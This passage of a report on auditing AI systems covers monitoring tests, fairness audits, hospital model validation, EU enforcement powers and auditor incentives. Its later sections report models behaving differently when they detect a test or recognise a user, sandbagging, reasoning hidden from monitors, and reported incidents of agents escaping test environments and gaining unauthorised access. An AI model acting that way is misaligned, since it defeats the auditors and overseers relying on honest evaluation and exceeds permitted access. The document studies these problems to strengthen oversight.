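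If the rate is 12% from the start, the logarithm of her money grows on average by 0.12 × ln 1.5 + 0.88 × ln 0.9565 ≈ 0.00954 per decision. The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so she reaches $20 after roughly 2.996 / 0.00954 ≈ 314 decisions. The true average is nearer 330, because her money usually overshoots $20. At 500 decisions a month, that takes about three weeks.

The method takes much longer to catch a problem if the system is sound at first. After one good month, the sceptic typically has about 1.5 cents left, and she then needs about 760 decisions to catch a rise to 12%. After a good year she needs about 5,600, or more than eleven months of checking. One remedy is to split the original dollar into twelve equal parts and start a new bet with one part each month, raising the alarm when all the bets together reach $20. The risk of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%, and a rise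 at the start of any month takes about 575 decisions to catch.

| Method | Chance of a false alarm in a sound year | Average number of decisions needed to catch a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly test | 46% | about 550 |
| Stricter monthly test | at most 5% | 700 to 800 |
| Single bet, error rate already 12% at the start | at most 5% | 314 to 330 |
| Single bet, rise after one good month | at most 5% | about 760 |
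| New bet each month | at most 5% | about 575 |

The table's figures for the monthly tests and monthly bets are calculated for a rise that comes at the start of a month. The ordinary monthly test is slightly faster than the monthly bets, but only because it allows many more false alarms.

A fixed λ also works best for only one size of increase in the error rate. If the rate rose from 8% to 10%, a bet designed to detect a rise to 12% would need more than 5,500 decisions, while one with λ at 0.27 would need about 1,200. Chugg and colleagues avoid having to guess the size of the increase by using an algorithm that starts with λ at zero and adjusts it after each result, so it bets little until the evidence starts to point one way.

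The researchers compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on three real datasets, including one on credit defaults, using models that treated two groups unequally. Repeating a conventional test without correction occasionally found the unfairness sooner, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Correcting for the repetition made the conventional test slower than the betting test. In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 sets of predictions. The betting test stayed within its limit on false alarms, while the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded its own. These experiments used stored data, so they did not test how the method performs when results arrive late or reviewers make mistakes. The method may also miss a fault that appears briefly and then goes away.

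### Watching for unequal treatment

The overall error rate can hide a problem in one group. Suppose a fifth of the bank's applicants are self-employed, and their error rate rises from 8% to 12% while everyone else's stays at 8%. The overall rate rises only to 8.8%, and the monthly test raises an alarm about 17% of the time. A separate test on the 100 or so self-employed applicants in the sample would still miss the rise more than half the time.

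The bank could re-examine more files from self-employed applicants and give each one less weight in the overall figure. Chugg and colleagues' method allows this uneven sampling if the auditor knows, or can estimate within limits, how far the sample differs from the real mix of applicants.

Auditors may also want to compare groups with one another. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, take credit approval as their example. A regulator allows a gap of up to δ between two groups' approval rates, and an auditor submits applications one at a time. After each answer, the auditor calculates

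Λ = log(L₁ / L₀)

where L₁ is the highest probability of the results so far under any gap larger than δ, and L₀ is the highest under any gap within δ. The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises above an upper limit, and compliance if it falls below a lower one. If the auditor runs out of permitted queries first, the result is inconclusive.

The gap can be measured in two ways. Statistical parity compares the groups' approval rates among all applicants. Equal opportunity compares them only among applicants who should have been approved, so it allows for real differences in the groups' finances. But it leaves the auditor with fewer cases, and the auditor needs to know which applicants should have been approved. At the bank, the specialists' decisions could supply that information.

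In experiments on benchmark datasets, equal-opportunity audits needed many more cases than statistical-parity audits, and both were often inconclusive when the true gap was close to δ. Seeing the model's numerical scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions could make a statistical-parity audit much shorter, but it helped little when the gap was near δ. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping limits as practical settings and do not claim the exact guarantee against false alarms that the betting method has.

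Some uncertainty is unavoidable when the true gap is close to the permitted one. In Chugg and colleagues' analysis, halving the distance between the two makes the expected test roughly four times as long. A regulator should therefore decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. If it counts as a pass, a company whose gap is slightly too large will usually pass.

### What outside checks found in hospitals

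Hospitals provide some of the most detailed evidence on AI systems already in use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how the model had performed in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The University of Michigan researchers used records from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

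The Epic Sepsis Model had an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning there was a 63% chance that it would give a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

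Epic disputed the study. Its own tests at three sites had given results of 0.76 to 0.83. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The bank could cause a similar dispute by counting a loan decision as wrong only if the applicant appealed and won.

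Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average of 0.65. Almost all of the variation came from real differences between the sites or studies rather than chance, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence that the system would do well at another.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it across 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Each system first tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version then sent the alerts while the old one calculated its scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, scoring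 between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The bank could test a new version of its assistant the same way, by running it in the background on live applications before letting it influence any decisions.

Wong and colleagues still recommend that every hospital validate the better model on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while another health system could set it at 37. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The results leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. Those patients became ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore such early scores.

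These studies covered a limited period and measured accuracy rather than lives saved, but they show how long a fault can go unnoticed or uncorrected. Hospitals had used the first model for about three years before the Michigan study appeared, and the second for more than three years before anyone published a test of it across several health systems. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

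### Who runs the monitor

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them under a post-market monitoring plan. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) studied the original proposal in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* and interpreted these plans as a form of auditing. Providers would document and analyse how their systems performed throughout each system's lifetime. Mökander and colleagues wanted legislators to replace vague requirements with verifiable criteria and to add safeguards where providers assess themselves.

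The EU has since moved towards more flexibility. According to a Council of the EU document, the proposal for the 2026 amendments removes the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan. Providers can more easily design a plan to suit their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare results across providers. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the monitoring duties as applying to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2026. Banks welcomed the postponement of the main high-risk rules for systems such as the loan assistant (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

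A developer can see patterns across many customers and repair the model, but it has a commercial interest in good results and may not see the files that would reveal mistakes. Epic's experience also suggests that a developer can, in good faith, choose a measure that makes its product look better than customers find it to be. The bank has the files, but it too has an interest in reporting few errors.

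An outside auditor could draw the random samples, keep the test files secret and employ the specialists. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor combine the results of automated monitoring and the slower reviews, and that companies warn auditors about planned changes. They also caution auditors against reacting to every small change. This arrangement gives the auditor much better evidence than an annual visit, but someone else should review the monitoring, or the auditor will be checking its own work.

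The third possibility is a live connection to the authority. Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), a panel appointed by the federal government, proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by how much harm they could do. Systems at the lowest level would need no special rules, and those at the highest would be fully or partially banned. For systems at the fourth level, which have "serious potential for harm", the law might require "always-on" oversight through a live interface.

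AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* gives credit scoring by near-monopoly companies as an example of the fourth level. A mistake by such a company could shut a person out of most loans, while an applicant wrongly refused by an ordinary bank can try another. The fictional bank might therefore fall into a lower level. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, welcomed much of the commission's report but thought it unclear how officials would sort thousands of systems into levels.

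A live connection would let an authority notice a sudden change without waiting for the company to report it. But officials could not tell from a stream of approvals and refusals which decisions were wrong, so they would still need specialists to re-examine a sample. Copying every applicant's file to a government computer would also create a serious privacy risk. The Data Ethics Commission wanted existing regulators in each industry to do most of the supervision, and stressed that they would need enough money, staff and technical equipment.

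The idea of risk levels fared better than the live interface. Mökander and colleagues name the German recommendations among the sources of the AI Act's risk-based approach, but the Act relies mainly on providers to monitor their own systems. In October 2021 the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv 2021) complained that the federal government's plans were too vague and fell well short of the commission's recommendations. It suspected that businesses were putting strong pressure on both the German government and the EU.

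A more limited connection could avoid much of the privacy problem. The bank's system could send the authority the model version, the number of decisions, the approval rate for each large group and the current total of the sceptic's bets, but no applicant's file. The authority could also use its own computer to choose which decisions the specialists re-examine, so that the bank could not leave out ones that reflect badly on it. If the sceptic's total reached $20, officials would know as soon as the bank did.

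## What auditors must be able to see

How much access auditors need depends on the claim they are checking. Specialists can count the fictional bank's wrong loan decisions using only the applicants' files and the lending rules. To find out why the decisions are wrong, they also need the assistant's instructions and logs. If the fault lies in the underlying model, they may need material that only the developer holds.

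### Queries, scores and settings

The most basic form of access, which researchers call "black-box" access, lets auditors send inputs to a system and read its outputs, but not see what happens inside. The bank's auditors could submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as whether the applicant is self-employed, and see whether the recommendation changes. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare this with crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. They think black-box access is more than enough in many cases, but suggest capping the number of queries because unlimited queries could in theory allow someone to reconstruct the model.

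Querying a system gives auditors only weak evidence about rare failures. If they submit 3,000 test applications and never see a particular fault, they can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 0.1% of applications, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. At 10,000 applications a month, the fault could affect about ten people each month. This calculation also holds only if the test applications resemble real ones. A fault that appears only when a document contains an unusual phrase could go undetected through far more than 3,000 ordinary queries.

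A developer can also show auditors the numerical scores behind each answer, the model's written instructions and the reasoning it produces before answering. The scores show whether the assistant refused a loan by a wide margin or a narrow one. Auditors who control the settings can switch off safety filters, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. If only the filter stops a model from helping with cyberattacks, an attacker who gets past it will have the model's full help. Auditors should test with the filters off to measure the worst case, and with them on to measure the product that customers use.

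### Weights and training data

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. With access to the weights, called "white-box" access, auditors can trace which parts of an application most influenced the model's recommendation. They can also train a copy a little further to see whether a seemingly missing ability appears. But nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by reading through billions of weights. Auditors must also confirm that the model they inspected is the one customers are using.

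Training data alone do not show auditors how a finished system behaves. Cen and colleagues point out that the same data can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that does not, depending on how the developer uses them. The data are better evidence of how careful the developer was, such as whether it removed poor-quality records and included enough people from each group. A description of the training procedure can help auditors find the cause of a fault, but it does not show how the finished model behaves either.

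In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors could not examine a model rigorously through queries alone. They wrote that auditors with access to the weights could mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests, so that they would know where to look.

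Cen and colleagues seem to disagree, but they asked what minimum access is needed to test a stated criterion, such as equal treatment of two groups. Queries are often enough for that, but they are much less able to show that a model has no dangerous ability, which is the kind of claim that matters most for frontier models.

Opinion has since moved towards Casper's position. Casper contributed to the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which ranks audits based mainly on queries lowest on its scale. The European Commission gained the power to demand access to weights the same year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams.

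### Documents and people

Incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions can show what an organisation knew and when. At the bank, they might show that staff had complained for months about self-employed applicants being wrongly refused. These records leave out any incidents that nobody noticed or wrote down.

Auditors can also use records to find systems they had not heard of. A developer may have internal research models, versions built for particular customers and tools with more freedom than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. One defence is compute accounting, a record of how the company used its computing power, though this is technically difficult. A large block of unexplained use could be an undisclosed training run.

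Too many documents can overwhelm auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

A loan officer might explain in five minutes something that no document would record, such as that nobody reads the files on Friday afternoons because the manager expects an empty queue by the weekend. But employees can be mistaken, and they may protect their colleagues or fear for their jobs. Auditors should check what they hear against the logs, and staff need a protected way to report problems without their managers knowing.

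### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", auditors examine one system. They query several versions of it, see the scores and reasoning, switch filters on and off, and run their own tests for dangerous abilities. They also interview a few key staff and receive some internal information. They take the company's statements about matters such as training largely at face value. Auditors at this level can find obvious gaps in the company's documents and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. They will miss abilities that take great skill to elicit, and anything the company hides.

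At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", auditors study one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They get "grey-box" access (access to part of a model's internals) and can remove every safeguard. They see samples of the training logs and data, records of past incidents, and the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This can expose negligence and selective reporting of good results. The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

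At AAL-3, "high assurance", auditors may examine anything in the company. They have white-box access to every model, read internal messages about safety and follow major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring checks for changes in behaviour and undisclosed training. The audit still relies on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. A very sophisticated deception, or tampering with the chips before they reached the company, could defeat the audit.

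AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams inspect its buildings at short notice, and its computers keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. An AAL-4 audit could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in established cryptography.

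| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | a few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | possible already |
| AAL-2 | months at least | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | several years | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | continuous | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

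The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In their summary, they describe both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but they later call AAL-3 at least "very difficult", which is slightly more hopeful.

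The scale does not cover companies that only use other firms' models, but the idea behind it applies to them too. The bank's auditors have direct evidence about the loan decisions, because specialists decided a sample of the applications again. They have only the developer's word that it has not changed the model without changing the version number. A single grade for the whole audit would hide that difference, so the auditors should grade the two conclusions separately.

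### What the EU can demand

The levels describe access that a company agrees to give, but in the EU the Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to provide it. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request the technical documents that a developer has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

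The next step is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing these rules, to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can ask for source code as well as the ability to query the model.

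Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the developer's employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, such as a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for the next round. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

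On paper, these powers go well beyond AAL-1, and white-box access to every part of a model resembles AAL-3. But the AI Office chooses when to start an evaluation under Article 92, and the article doesn't require evaluations to recur. An evaluation also concerns the model rather than the products built on it, so the AI Office could use one to examine the model beneath the bank's assistant, but not to obtain the bank's loan files.

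The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026) date the requests to 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported only that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

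Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, these companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, while the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. It wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The answers about access could give the AI Office its first systematic comparison of what auditors are allowed to see.

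Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests publicly in October. Legal experts disagree on whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents.

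The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An earlier count, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, covered everyone at the office who worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. It cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With a team this small, the office will probably use its full right to inspect every part of a model on only one or two developers at a time, and the right will probably matter most as a threat.

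### When the model recognises a test

Even an auditor with generous access can get a false result if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

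Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots, including on hazardous tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and 39% of the time otherwise. The other two open-weight models (models anyone can download) showed a difference in the same direction. Suppose the suspicion caused DeepSeek's difference, and a model with the same rates suspected a test in half of trials but never in real use. The test would then show an unsafe rate of 31.5%, while the real rate would be 39%.

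The cause is uncertain because the danger may also have been easier to see in the trials that aroused suspicion. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one trial, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated evaluation, but poured the liquid anyway.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026. They gave Anthropic's Claude 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The identities appeared in an email address, a folder name and a memory file, where Claude would normally find them in Anthropic's coding tool. Claude then did four tasks unrelated to the user. It predicted its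 own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests.

The average effects were small. With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues produced weaker shifts in the same direction.

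The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in Claude's predicted behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the results for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI companies.

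Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. However, the name with the largest effect varies between models. When the team repeated the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name had the largest effect and Askell's ranked 45th.

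It is becoming harder for auditors to spot such shifts by reading a model's reasoning. The user's identity appeared in 64% of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in fewer than 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models, whose behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

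The researchers did not find these effects obviously harmful, and none of their tasks resembled loan decisions. But an auditor who logs in with the email address of a well-known testing organisation may be measuring how the model treats auditors. *Social Priors* (2026) makes the related point that models' beliefs about users affect how much the models trust and cooperate with them, while standard evaluations typically keep the user the same. Auditors can reduce the problem by repeating their tests under several ordinary identities. At the bank, they could submit test applications from a loan officer's usual account.

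### Should auditors watch in secret?

Chiodo went further, telling Krywko that test environments cannot be trusted alone and that auditors need a way to sample a model's behavior when it has not detected them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, was not convinced by having people review random interactions, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

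What auditors need to see depends on the harm. Wrong loan decisions are common and a bank can usually correct them, so a random sample of real decisions is the best evidence available. Help with a biological weapon is so rare that a random sample would almost certainly miss it, and so serious that auditors cannot wait for a real case. They have to create the dangerous situation themselves, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

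With deeper access, auditors could make a test look like ordinary work by replaying real requests with personal details removed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors at AAL-2 to use a model's internals to look for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, mainly because they worried that auditors would learn too little from queries. The possibility that a model adapts to its examiners strengthens their case, because auditors could then also draw wrong conclusions from queries.

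The Commission may require the developer to switch off its logs. Doing so hides the test from the company, but it does not solve this problem because the model still receives every question.

### Keeping the secrets safe

Developers object that each outsider with access adds to the risk of theft or leaks. The danger is real, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, and the company cannot get the copy back.

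The risk comes mainly from copying, though, and auditors seldom need their own copy. They can work on the company's premises, or on monitored devices the company provides, and take away only their results. Security concerns are also a reason for audits, because a company can protect its public product well but leave the stored weights exposed, and outsiders will not know unless someone independent examines its security.

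Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor who learns a clever training method cannot forget it. Cen and colleagues think the training procedure reveals more intellectual property than anything else auditors might request. They also think it may be too much to ask every developer for full access to its trained model. This is a fair point for a small firm with a simple product, but a weaker one for a frontier developer whose claims nobody can check any other way.

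Companies considering a merger face a similar difficulty because they must examine each other's secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. They often use a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space for the sensitive material, and a "clean team", whose members may read it but stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise agree not to advise a rival developer. This matters because a few auditing firms may end up working for all the main competitors.

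Another safeguard is to split the audit team, so that one group studies the weights, another the training data and a third the company's records. Cen and colleagues observe that someone with the data, the procedure and the model could recreate the whole system, and splitting the team prevents any one person from having all three. But the groups may fail to connect their findings. One might notice that the training data contain few self-employed people, while another finds that the model makes more errors about them. A lead auditor needs to see both findings, but not the raw data or the weights, to suspect that one explains the other.

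Privacy matters most at the bank, where the evidence consists of payslips and bank statements. Removing names protects applicants but can destroy evidence. If auditors suspect that the assistant treats applicants with foreign-sounding names differently, they need the names, or invented ones that resemble them.

These safeguards can weaken an audit, because a company that hosts the auditors on its own computers can watch which files they open and which tests they run. Brundage and colleagues want closed test environments to prevent this. Contracts can add penalties for leaks. In the EU, the Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain them.

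Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company still refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. They propose arbitration for genuine disputes. If the developer would not let the bank's auditors compare the current model with the one they had audited, the auditors could still report how many loan decisions were wrong. But they should state that the developer refused the comparison and give no assurance that the model was unchanged.

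## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

An auditor who has seen everything can still write a lenient report. Suppose the fictional bank chooses its own auditor, pays it $200,000 a year and can replace it when the contract ends. If the auditor finds that 12% of loan decisions are wrong, above the bank's 10% ceiling, it could lose the contract by reporting this. Even without a bribe or a request from the bank, it may count doubtful decisions as correct or leave the worst month out of the sample.

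In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues observed that companies hire and pay their own auditors in fields from accounting to environmental protection, and knew of no market that worked otherwise. They cited a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies issuing debt and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake.

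### A trial in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factories chose and paid their auditors, though the scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the state's pollution board every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

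Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

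- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

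Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-particle readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
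| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means 75% to 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the table is still suspiciously high.

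Several firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The share of readings these firms reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished plants. It usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but did so in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was only slightly over. Plants just above the limit therefore risked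 little if an auditor reported their readings honestly.

The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

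The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and change nothing. If repeat measurements were the only change, plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

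### What carries over to AI

The incentive is the same whether the client owns a dye works or a language model. Repeat measurements would also work well for the bank. Suppose its auditor re-examined 500 loan decisions, found 60 wrong and reported only 40. If an independent team rechecked a random 100 of those files, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 20 hidden errors, and would find four on average. Honest specialists sometimes disagree, so a single discrepancy would be weak evidence of misreporting, but four that all favoured the bank would be stronger evidence.

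Test results are easier to recheck for an AI system than for a factory. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can preserve the exact model version the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it. An auditor's judgement is harder to recheck, because two competent people could interview the same staff and disagree about whether a company's safety team has real power. If an authority paid auditors for agreeing with the checkers on such questions, the auditors would learn to guess what the checkers would write.

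Random assignment needs many auditors who can do roughly the same job. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms and hundreds of similar plants. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, each with its own systems, and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client is expensive, as in financial accounting.

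The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they expected the board to act on the auditors' reports. An AI developer that expects no consequences from a bad report has much less reason to change, even if its auditor is honest. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### What accountants tried after Enron

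American accounting faced the same problem when Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars from Enron as a consultant. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of listed companies under a private, non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit, inspects and investigates auditors' work, and fines those who break the rules. The Act also restricts the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

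Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of outside directors, rather than the managers being audited, now chooses them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea.

For AI, appointment by an authority is the strongest of these remedies, because it stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. But officials could choose poorly or favour firms they know. Drawing at random from a list of qualified auditors would limit favouritism, provided the list was long enough.

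An authority could charge each developer according to its revenue and pay auditors from the pooled fees, so that an auditor's income would not depend on what it reports. The authority would then have to set the auditors' fee. If it set the fee too low, auditors would be paid less than a proper audit costs, as they were in Gujarat.

Rotation stops an auditor from relying on one client indefinitely, but each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, limits auditors to ten consecutive years with the same company. Gujarat's limit was three years, but false reports were still common, perhaps because an auditor known for leniency could easily find another client.

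A cooling-off period addresses conflicts of interest that come from job prospects rather than fees. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to please it now. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's most senior executives worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. Such a rule has a bigger drawback in AI, because the people best able to audit frontier models often come from frontier developers and may want to go back.

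A ban on consulting prevents auditors from reviewing their own work. If the bank's auditor had designed the monthly test of 500 decisions, it would be reluctant to report that the test missed a serious fault. The ban also removes the temptation to go easy on an audit to win a larger consulting contract.

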